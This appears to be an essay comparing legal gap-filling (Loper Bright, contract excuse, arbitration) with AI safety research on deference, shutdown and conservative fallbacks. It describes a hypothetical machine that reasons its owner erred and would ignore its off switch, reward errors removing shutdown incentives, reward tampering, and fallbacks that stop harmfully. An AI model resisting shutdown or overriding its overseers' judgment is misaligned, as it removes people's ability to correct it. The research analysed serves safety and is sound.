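The Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright* (2024). The Court held 6–3 that courts must use their own judgment about whether an agency has acted within its authority, and may not defer to the agency just because a statute is ambiguous (ELR, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, 2024). It relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts reviewing agency action to decide the relevant questions of law themselves (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *After Chevron*, 2024).

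Courts no longer treat an ambiguity in a statute as a delegation in itself, but Congress can still delegate openly. Chafetz (2024) told a congressional hearing that the best reading of a statute may be that it gives an agency discretion, and that courts may still find an agency's views persuasive.

For new statutes, this works like an information-forcing default about who decides. Drafters don't need to foresee any particular gap to respond to it, because they can give an agency power over "matters not provided for." Courts may still read such a grant narrowly under the major questions doctrine. Both that doctrine and this change come too late for the drafters of older statutes, who could reasonably have left a point vague because they expected the agency to settle it.

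The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group critical of the decision, recalls that opponents of *Chevron* expected Congress to legislate more once agencies stopped doing its work. The law professor Abbe Gluck writes that anyone who read only *Loper Bright* would think the Court saw itself in a continuing dialogue with Congress, though much of the Court's practice contradicts this. The record of overrides gives little reason to hope that Congress will take over. In 2014, Christiansen and Eskridge predicted that agencies would increasingly update old statutes while Congress was deadlocked and that the Court would usually accept this, but *Loper Bright* makes such updating much harder.

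### Agreements for an unfamiliar world

O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* considers people who want to make binding agreements now about a world transformed by advanced AI. It divides their ignorance into three kinds. Under *uncertainty*, they know the possible outcomes but not which will occur, as with a coin toss. Under *indeterminacy*, they don't know what the possible outcomes are, as when someone rolls a die without knowing how many sides it has. Under *unfamiliarity*, they may know what will happen but have no experience of it, like someone travelling to a country for the first time.

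If the parties face only uncertainty and there are few possible outcomes, they can write a term for each. Indeterminacy and unfamiliarity make this much harder. O'Keefe therefore recommends that the parties set limits now and agree to be bound by certain decisions that people who know more will make later within those limits. O'Keefe calls this "constrained temporal decision transmission" and identifies five existing legal tools for it.

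| Tool | Who decides later | What limits the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Option to accept an offer later | The person who holds the option | The terms of the offer |
| Impossibility doctrines | A court | Circumstances must have changed dramatically |
| Standards such as "best efforts" | A court, if the parties disagree | The wording of the standard |
| Renegotiation | The parties | The events that release them from the old terms |
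| Third-party resolution | An expert, a dispute board or an arbitrator | The authority the parties granted |

Suppose a company promises a charity 1% of its profits if advanced AI makes the company extremely rich. If AI changes the economy so much that profits no longer measure wealth, the company could keep its promise and give almost nothing. A clause might let an arbitrator replace "profits" with whatever best measures the company's gains at the time. This would better protect the charity against a change in the economy, but both sides would depend more on the arbitrator.

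The parties must write any limit on the arbitrator in today's concepts, so it has the same problem as the original term. Limiting the arbitrator to "accounting profits, adjusted for inflation" recreates that problem, while asking only for "a fair share" leaves the arbitrator almost complete freedom. O'Keefe acknowledges that lawyers did not design these tools for changes as radical as advanced AI, and presents them as starting points.

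### Why an AI system might defer

An arbitrator has power because the parties gave it to her and courts will enforce her decision, but an AI system might defer to a human because it expects the human to know something it doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this kind of deference.

Imagine a household robot that finds a box of old letters. It estimates a 60% chance that throwing the box out is worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Throwing the box out therefore has an expected value of 2, while switching itself off has a value of 0. The robot can also tell her its plan and let her switch it off if she objects. If she knows what she wants, she will stop it only when the letters matter to her, so waiting for her decision has an expected value of 6. A robot whose only goal is to serve her interests will therefore wait,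 even without a rule telling it to obey.

The advantage of waiting shrinks if the owner makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is better than acting as long as she is wrong less than 40% of the time. If the robot learns more about her and becomes 95% sure that she would want the box gone, waiting is better only if her error rate is below 5%. If the robot is certain, it gains nothing by waiting, even if she never makes mistakes.

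This is reasonable if the robot's confidence is justified. But the calculation assumes that the robot's list of things she might care about includes the one that matters, and in an unforeseen contingency it may not.

The factory owner of 1890 listed the workshop's dangers as blades, dust, smoke and fire. Years later, a lump of radium arrives, and the owner, who has read about radiation burns, presses the machine's off switch. The machine finds none of the listed dangers and puts the chance that the workshop is safe at 99.9%. It expects the owner to press the switch 95% of the time when there is danger and 5% of the time when there isn't, so the press raises its estimate of the chance of danger from 0.1% to only about 2%. It concludes that he has probably made a mistake, which gives it a reason to ignore the switch if it can.

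Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives several scenarios in which programming errors in an agent's reward function remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. He argues for systems that would obey even if the designers got some beliefs and values wrong, for example because obedience depends only on one small, carefully checked component. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, found that a robot performs worse when its model leaves out features that the human cares about. They recommend erring on the side of obedience.

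### What asking for help can guarantee

An agent can also ask for help before it acts. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that must act repeatedly, risking an irreparable disaster each time. Small risks add up, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. It can't learn by trial and error, because its first serious error may be irreparable, but it can ask a mentor what to do.

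They first show that, in general, the agent must either keep asking at a steady rate forever or be almost certain to cause a disaster. They then assume that the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn and that similar situations call for similar actions. Under those assumptions, their method lets the agent ask less and less often, while the difference between its safety record and the mentor's shrinks towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., 2025) extends this approach to environments in which one action affects later situations.

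These guarantees measure the agent against its mentor. If the mentor has never heard of radiation, an agent that performs as well as the mentor will walk into a workshop full of radium. The assumption about similar situations can also fail. In a camera image, a lump of radium ore may look like any other stone, so an agent that asks only about things that look unfamiliar will not ask about it.

### Four conditions for waiting

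Leaving an answer until later works only if all four of these hold:

- Somebody notices the gap.
- Someone competent to decide is still there.
- The decision can wait.
- The question can be put in terms that person understands.

In law, people usually notice gaps because somebody is losing money or liberty. Agencies also help. In Christiansen and Eskridge's study, the Justice Department or another federal agency played a visible part in 70% of the overrides, partly by bringing problems to Congress's attention. An AI system often has no opposing party or agency to point out a gap, and tests of current models suggest that they seldom ask about a constraint nobody has mentioned. An arbitrator, an off switch and a mentor cannot help the corridor agent at square 4, because its table gives an answer there and nothing prompts a question.

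Even when somebody notices, the person who should decide may be missing or too busy. A company can dissolve before its contract ends, and Congress may be unable to pass a bill. Developers of AI systems also have to consider how many questions they can answer. A system that handles a million tasks a day and asks a question on one in every thousand produces 1,000 questions. If a careful reviewer can answer 50 a day, the developer needs 20 reviewers. With fewer, some questions will go unanswered or get a hasty reply, and in the off-switch game a hasty reviewer's errors reduce the value of asking.

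How long a decision can wait depends on what happens in the meantime. Congress took nine years to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate cigarettes, and people kept smoking during that time. The child in the Calvert case needed a legal parent during childhood. A captain who finds the canal closed can radio the shipper and anchor for a day, but not for a month if the cargo is fruit. Delay is a particular problem with AI systems, because one that makes thousands of decisions an hour could do a great deal before anyone reads its question. So even an interpreter that intends to defer needs a rule for what to do until the answer comes.

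The last condition is the hardest to meet after an ontological shift, because the AI system may have to explain the gap using concepts the human lacks. Some evidence suggests that people can learn such concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself without studying human games.

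The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal values for patterns that corresponded to strategies in its play. They kept a pattern only if another neural network could learn it from examples and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games, which suggested that people did not already know it. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions that illustrated these concepts, saw the moves AlphaZero would have chosen, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than they had at the start.

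The players didn't need a word for a concept to use it, which is encouraging for anyone who has to ask a human an unfamiliar question. But four players are a small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. The researchers had also discarded every concept that a second network failed to learn, so the experiment can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts humans could learn. Chess is also an unusually favourable case, because the grandmasters already shared a board and rules with AlphaZero and had spent their lives studying them.

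The grandmasters also shared the chess system's goal, so they could judge a new idea by whether it helped them win. A factory owner who learns what radiation is must still decide how much exposure is acceptable for his workers, given what he earns from the radium. If an AI system teaches him the concept through examples, his decision may depend on whether it shows him burned hands or a patient whose tumour has shrunk.

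## Falling back on caution

A factory owner who has just learned what radiation is may need weeks to decide how much exposure he will accept. The machine that runs his workshop has to act in the meantime, and it may have no good estimate of his answer. It can still use a *conservative fallback*, a rule that limits the possible loss in a case nobody provided for, without working out what the specifier wanted. For instance, it can lock the radium away.

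### When a court lets a party off

Contract law has an old fallback for surprises. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller who fails to deliver is not in breach if some event has made delivery impracticable and "a basic assumption on which the contract was made" was that the event would not happen. Under the official comment, a higher cost is not enough by itself, and neither is a rise or collapse in the market, since that is the risk people take on when they fix a price. A severe shortage after a war, an embargo or a local crop failure can be enough, so the farmer who lost his peas to a hurricane has a good defence.

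A related doctrine, *frustration of purpose*, covers parties who could still perform but no longer have any reason to. In *Krell v. Henry* (1903), a man rented an apartment for two days to watch Edward VII's coronation procession. The king fell ill, the procession did not take place, and the court released the tenant.

In such cases, the court usually ends the contract instead of writing in its best estimate of the term the parties would have wanted.

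### Why a court should excuse only large surprises

Anderlini and colleagues model a court that must decide when to void a contract. A buyer and a seller fix a price for a good that normally costs a known amount to make. Occasionally an unusual event makes the cost much higher. The seller is risk-averse, so she would give up some of her average profit to avoid a large loss. Before delivery, the buyer can spend money to make the good more valuable to him, for instance by training his staff to use it.

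If the court enforces the contract, the price stays fixed and the buyer keeps the whole return on its investment. If the court voids the contract, the two renegotiate, and in the model the seller then takes the entire gain. Voiding therefore insures the seller but discourages the buyer from investing.

Suppose the buyer chooses *e* between 0 and 1, and spending 50*e*² adds 100*e* to the value of the good. If he expects the court to uphold the contract with probability *h*, his best choice is *e* = *h*.

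| Chance that the court voids the contract | Buyer spends | Value added | Net gain to the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 10% | 40.5 | 90 | 49.5 |
| 20% | 32 | 80 | 48 |
| 30% | 24.5 | 70 | 45.5 |

Now suppose there are three kinds of surprise, each with a 10% chance. The seller would pay 8 more than her expected loss to avoid the risk of the largest, 1 more for the middle one and 0.1 more for the smallest. Excusing her when the largest occurs is worth 8 and costs the pair 0.5 in lost investment. Excusing her when the middle one occurs as well would add 1 in value but cost another 1.5, so the court should enforce the contract in that case.

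The buyer's spending depends only on how often he expects the court to void the contract. The court should therefore excuse the seller only from the surprises that would hurt the seller most. Anderlini and colleagues prove that the best rule in their model is to void the contract when the potential change in costs exceeds a threshold and enforce it otherwise. This rule always excuses the seller from some risks, because the largest risks grow without limit while the lost investment does not. It never excuses the seller from every risk, because insurance against a tiny risk is worth almost nothing.

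To apply this rule, the court must know roughly how large an effect such an event can have. It cannot know the parties' exact costs. If it could, the parties could have written a price that followed those costs and would not have needed an excuse. The court must also decide which later cases are similar, since future parties will react to the precedent. After excusing a carrier because the Suez Canal closed, it might do the same when any canal closes, or when anything makes shipping more expensive.

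In the model, the parties know that surprises happen, how likely they are and what they might cost, but can't describe them in the contract. If the parties had never conceived of the event, the case for excusing them would be stronger, because the buyer can't cut his spending in response to an excuse he doesn't expect, though he might still notice how often courts void contracts like his.

The parties can also renegotiate. By the time the court voids the contract, both understand what has happened and can agree on a new price, so in the model they always complete the trade. The excuse removes an instruction that no longer fits and lets people who have seen the event write a new one. A fallback is much less attractive when nobody is available to do that.

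### The case against excuse

Johnston's *An Economic Perspective on Contractual Excuse* argues that courts should hardly ever excuse anyone from performing a contract, and finds that this is how they behave. When American states closed businesses in 2020 to slow the spread of COVID-19, many tenants stopped paying rent and claimed that the closures excused them. Several legal scholars agreed, but courts almost never did unless the lease contained a *force majeure* clause, which releases a party after certain events, and the court read that clause as covering the closures.

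Johnston's economic argument starts with the idea that people sign contracts for future delivery, instead of waiting and buying on the day, because a fixed price protects both sides against changes in the market. Wars and pandemics move markets, so a court that excuses one side after such events takes away the other's protection when it is most needed.

A court also doesn't have to excuse the seller to prevent waste. Suppose the price of a machine is 200, and a surprise raises the cost of making it to 500, while it is worth only 300 to the buyer. If the court enforces the contract, the seller would lose 300 by performing and the buyer would gain 100, so the seller can pay the buyer between 100 and 300 to be released. If the court excuses the seller, she pays nothing and the buyer loses the 100 he expected to gain. Nobody makes the machine in either case, so the rule affects only who bears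 the loss.

Johnston also sees a benefit in making a party pay for an excuse. A supplier who asks for a broad force majeure clause reveals that her promise is less reliable than it looks, and her customer can invest accordingly. On this argument, refusing to excuse parties is an information-forcing default, and it works only for events somebody can describe at least broadly. The other two arguments hold even for events nobody could have imagined.

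When the parties write their own excuse clause, a court still has to decide how large a surprise must be to excuse a party, much as it would without the clause. Anderlini and colleagues give the example of a clause that covers any cause beyond a party's reasonable control. Half an inch of snow that slows a delivery truck is beyond anyone's control, but no court would excuse the delay.

They suggest that firms may choose a state's law partly for the amount of insurance its courts provide. Johnston reports that firms most often choose New York, where courts almost never grant an excuse that is not in the contract. This is some evidence that commercial parties want little insurance of this kind, although they may choose New York for its experienced judges.

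### The same result for two purposes

If a court voids two firms' contract after a crop failure, neither firm can enforce anything, just as if they had left out the quantity. Courts refuse to enforce contracts that omit the quantity so that firms will include it, and this rule works best if courts rarely have to apply it. The excuse for a crop failure, by contrast, is meant to limit a loss, so it works well if it leaves the firms with as little damage as possible, even if no firm ever changes its contracts in response.

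This affects how harsh the rule should be. If a robot stops whenever its instructions don't cover a situation, making the stops more burdensome gives its designers a reason to fill the gaps they can foresee, but only adds to the loss from gaps they can't.

Designers of AI systems could avoid some of this conflict by separating the two purposes. The robot can stop as harmlessly as possible, and a regulator can later fine the company, as the specifier, for gaps it should have foreseen. That way, people near the robot don't suffer a bad outcome for the sake of better drafting. The regulator still has to judge in hindsight which gaps were foreseeable, but it can take its time.

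### A reward function as evidence

An AI system can also apply a fallback by itself if it can tell when its instructions no longer cover its situation. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gave an early method for this. In its example, an engineer named Alice expects her robot to encounter lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function that sends it to a target quickly and keeps it off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered, so whatever value her function gives lava is accidental.

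They propose that the robot treat the reward function as evidence of what Alice wants, not as a definition of it, and interpret that evidence in light of the environment she had in mind. If she wants *w*\*, the chance that she writes the function *w* is proportional to exp(*β* × *V*), where *V* is how good the behaviour produced by *w* would be in the training environment, judged by *w*\*, and *β* measures how skilled she is at writing reward functions. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the function she wrote to the goals she might have.

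Suppose reaching the target is worth 10 and each square of dirt is worth −1. A square of lava might be worth −10, 0 or 10 to Alice. Her training map had no lava, so all three values would have produced the same behaviour there, and her reward function is no evidence for any of them. If they started out equally likely, they still are. The robot can take a short route over two squares of dirt and two of lava, or a long one over eight squares of dirt.

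| True value of a lava square | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −12 | 2 |
| 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 28 | 2 |
| Average | 8 | 2 |

A robot that chose the route with the best average outcome would drive through the lava. The robot therefore has to be averse to risk as well as aware that it doesn't know what Alice wants. For example, it could choose the route with the better worst case, which is the long one.

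Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simple grid world called Lavaland. The designer's reward function did well on a training map without lava, and the robot then had to cross a map that contained some. A robot that took the function literally drove straight through the lava, but one that treated it as evidence of what the designer wanted went around. The second robot still avoided the lava in a harder version, where the designer had no lava detector and the robot had only raw sensor readings that differed by terrain.

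The method also helped when two sensors that had always agreed began to give different readings. Some squares registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The literal robot headed for those squares, while the cautious one went to a target that registered on both sensors. California's parentage law had a similar problem once one woman could provide the egg and another could give birth, but no claimant satisfied both tests.

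In Lavaland, lava produced readings unlike anything on the training map. Radium ore would not look unfamiliar to the robot's camera, so the robot would get no warning. The robot may also make the opposite mistake and avoid a smooth new road because it is as unfamiliar as lava.

Later researchers kept the central assumption but changed what the robot does with its uncertainty. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the robot asks the designer to choose among candidate reward functions, which adds deference to the method. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to plan cautiously. The robot can plan for the worst goal on each square separately, or for a single worst goal over the whole route. If Alice might object to mud or to sand, but not to both, the first approach counts both objections against a route that crosses mud and sand, while the second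 counts only one. The robot can also score each square relative to a familiar one, so that a goal that gives everything a low score doesn't dominate the decision.

The approach is harder to apply to language models because nobody can list the situations their developers had in mind when they assembled the training data, whereas Alice can list the terrains on her map.

### An agent that assumes the worst

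*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that is uncertain how the world works. The agent has a list of world-models, each specifying what it would observe and what reward it would receive after any sequence of actions. It assigns each model a probability and updates these probabilities as it learns. To choose a plan, it takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold *β*. It then picks the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest.

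Suppose a delivery robot has four models and is considering a shortcut it has never tried. Rewards run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Probability | Expected reward: shortcut | Expected reward: usual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Second | 25% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Third | 12% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Fourth | 3% | 0 | 0.5 |

With *β* at 80%, the robot considers only the first two models, so the worst case for the shortcut is 0.8 and the robot takes the shortcut. If *β* is raised to 95%, the robot also considers the third model. The worst case drops to 0.1, so the robot keeps to its usual route.

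Such an agent would never learn anything new by itself, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor who can choose actions for it. At each step, the agent picks one world-model and one guess about the mentor's behaviour at random, according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. Suppose that estimate is 0.9, and the highest worst-case value the agent can get by acting itself is 0.5. The agent hands over to the mentor if the difference, 0.4, is larger than a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, which happens 20% of the time. If its own worst-case value were 0.1, it would hand over 40% of the time. As an exception to this rule, it always hands over when that value is 0.

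They prove three results about this agent. Its performance eventually approaches or exceeds the mentor's. The probability that it asks the mentor falls towards zero. And designers can set *β* so that, with a probability as close to certainty as they like, the agent never causes a given kind of event unless the mentor has already caused one.

The third result matters most for unforeseen contingencies because the designers don't have to describe the event. If nobody has ever flooded the warehouse, a sufficiently pessimistic robot probably won't be the first to do it, even if its designers never thought of floods. But this protection ends once the event has happened. If the mentor brings radium into a workshop without knowing what it does, the agent has a precedent for doing the same.

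The proofs assume that the agent's list of world models includes the true world and that its list of mentor models includes the way the mentor really acts. The first assumption is mild if the list contains every world that a computer program could simulate, but no real machine can calculate with such a list. Cohen and Hutter accept this and hope that practical approximations will keep the benefits. The right amount of pessimism is also hard to choose. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

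### Caution depends on concepts too

Designers have to write a fallback in terms of some concepts. An ontological shift may affect the concepts in "stop", "avoid harm" and "do only what you can undo" as much as it affects "diamond".

Suppose the factory machine of 1890 is allowed to move things as long as it can put them back. It stores a box of radium under the workers' lunch table for a month, then returns it to the shelf. The machine checks only its list of blades, dust, smoke and fire, so it finds the workshop unchanged. The workers' radiation exposure is permanent, but the machine has no concept of it and classes the move as reversible.

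An instruction to stop can also fail. Designers may write it for one program on one computer. If the system later runs as a hundred programs that start and restart one another, halting the original program may change very little, and it's unclear whether "the system" has stopped.

Cohen and Hutter's agent partly escapes this objection. Its models can be any programs, so they aren't limited to the designers' vocabulary, and its guarantee covers kinds of events that nobody has named. The agent's goal also keeps its meaning when its model changes, because the goal is a reward signal that the agent receives directly. But the thermometer problem remains, because the designers care about the warehouse and the agent's goal is a number. The agent would probably not be the first to tamper with that number, since tampering would be unprecedented. However, the guarantee can only cover events that leave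 some trace in the record of the agent's actions, observations and rewards, so it doesn't cover harm that no sensor registers.

Designers can also put the fallback outside the agent's model, so that a change in the agent's ontology doesn't affect it. A fuse cuts the current at a certain level regardless of what the appliance is computing. Similarly, an operator can make an AI system's access to a building or a bank account expire every Friday unless a person renews it. The access ends even if nobody notices a gap in the instructions, which helps when the instructions still give a definite but wrong answer.

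But such devices are crude. Access that expires every Friday interrupts much useful work, and the person who renews it may see nothing wrong. The designers also chose what the device measures. Engineers designed fuses to protect against too much current because they knew it starts fires, but a fuse offers no protection against radium. So the objection holds for any fallback that the agent has to interpret, but for a physical or timed fallback it holds only where the designers' own concepts were inadequate.

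### When stopping does harm

A saw that stops when something unexpected happens is usually safe. A hospital ventilator that stops may kill the patient.

Suppose the software that runs a ventilator gets a reading that its instructions don't cover. If it carries on, there is a 10% chance of a loss of 100 and otherwise no loss. If it shuts down, the loss is 40 for certain, because nurses need time to connect another machine. Carrying on is much better, since its expected loss is only 10. But a rule based only on the worst case would shut the ventilator down, because 40 is less than 100.

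Carrying on is better as long as the chance of disaster is below 40%. But after an unforeseen event, the software may have no sound basis for putting the chance at 10% rather than 50%. This is why people want a fallback that needs no probabilities, but the worst-case rule relies on the assumption that stopping is safe.

The designers can usually check that assumption beforehand. They may not know what unexpected situation the ventilator will face, but they know what happens to the patient if it stops. They can therefore give it a different fallback, such as keeping its last safe setting and sounding an alarm, and they can make stopping less dangerous by putting a spare machine next to the bed. The captain's shipper can also prepare without foreseeing the event, by telling him before he sails that the cargo is fruit and that he shouldn't anchor for long.

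Choosing a safe fallback is harder for systems that do many kinds of work. A general-purpose AI agent may edit a document one hour and manage a power supply the next, and no single way of stopping is safe for both. Its designers need either a separate fallback for each kind of work or a rule for choosing among them, which the agent has to interpret.

### What developers tell their models to do

AI developers now publish documents describing how their models should behave, including when no instruction covers the situation. These documents combine estimation, deference and caution in different ways.

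Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should first estimate the intention behind a request, looking beyond its literal words, and ask for clarification where appropriate. When it is acting on a user's behalf and the user's goals are unclear, it should lean towards caution and limit the harm from irreversible mistakes.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models also begins with a best estimate. It says that it leaves many questions open and asks the model to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, in light of Anthropic's explanations and broader intentions. During long tasks, the model should find ways to keep working without constant questions, but pausing for human confirmation is usually most worthwhile just before a destructive action. For a few absolute prohibitions, the constitution relies on a pure fallback, which is refusing to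 act. The model can always comply with all of these prohibitions by refusing, though the document adds that doing so can still conflict with the model's other values.

Microsoft AI gives human control a more prominent place in its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes it as a 37-page guide to model development in 2027 and beyond. The code bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). A Chinese news report, Huxiu's *微软开始强调“人类控制权”* (2026), adds that people must be able to interrupt or correct a model at any time and that a model may not expand the goals of its task. It also reports that Microsoft would accept less general and less autonomous models rather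 than pursue a superintelligence that might get around its safety constraints.

The ban on expanding goals limits how far a model can rely on its best estimate of what the user wants. Suppose a model is cleaning up a database and finds a fault in a neighbouring system that its user would probably want fixed. If the model followed its best estimate, it might fix the fault. Under Microsoft's draft, it would have to report the fault and leave it alone. This stops the model from making repairs the user would have wanted, but it also prevents the model from acting on a mistaken idea of what the user wants.

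OpenAI's and Anthropic's advice about irreversible or destructive actions works only if the model recognises such an action. In tests by Huang and colleagues, agents seldom asked about unstated constraints, even in ordinary computer tasks. Microsoft's shutdown rule does not depend on the model's judgment, because a person decides when to use it. But that person still needs a reason to press the switch, and may not have one if the model's instructions have stopped fitting the world without any obvious sign.
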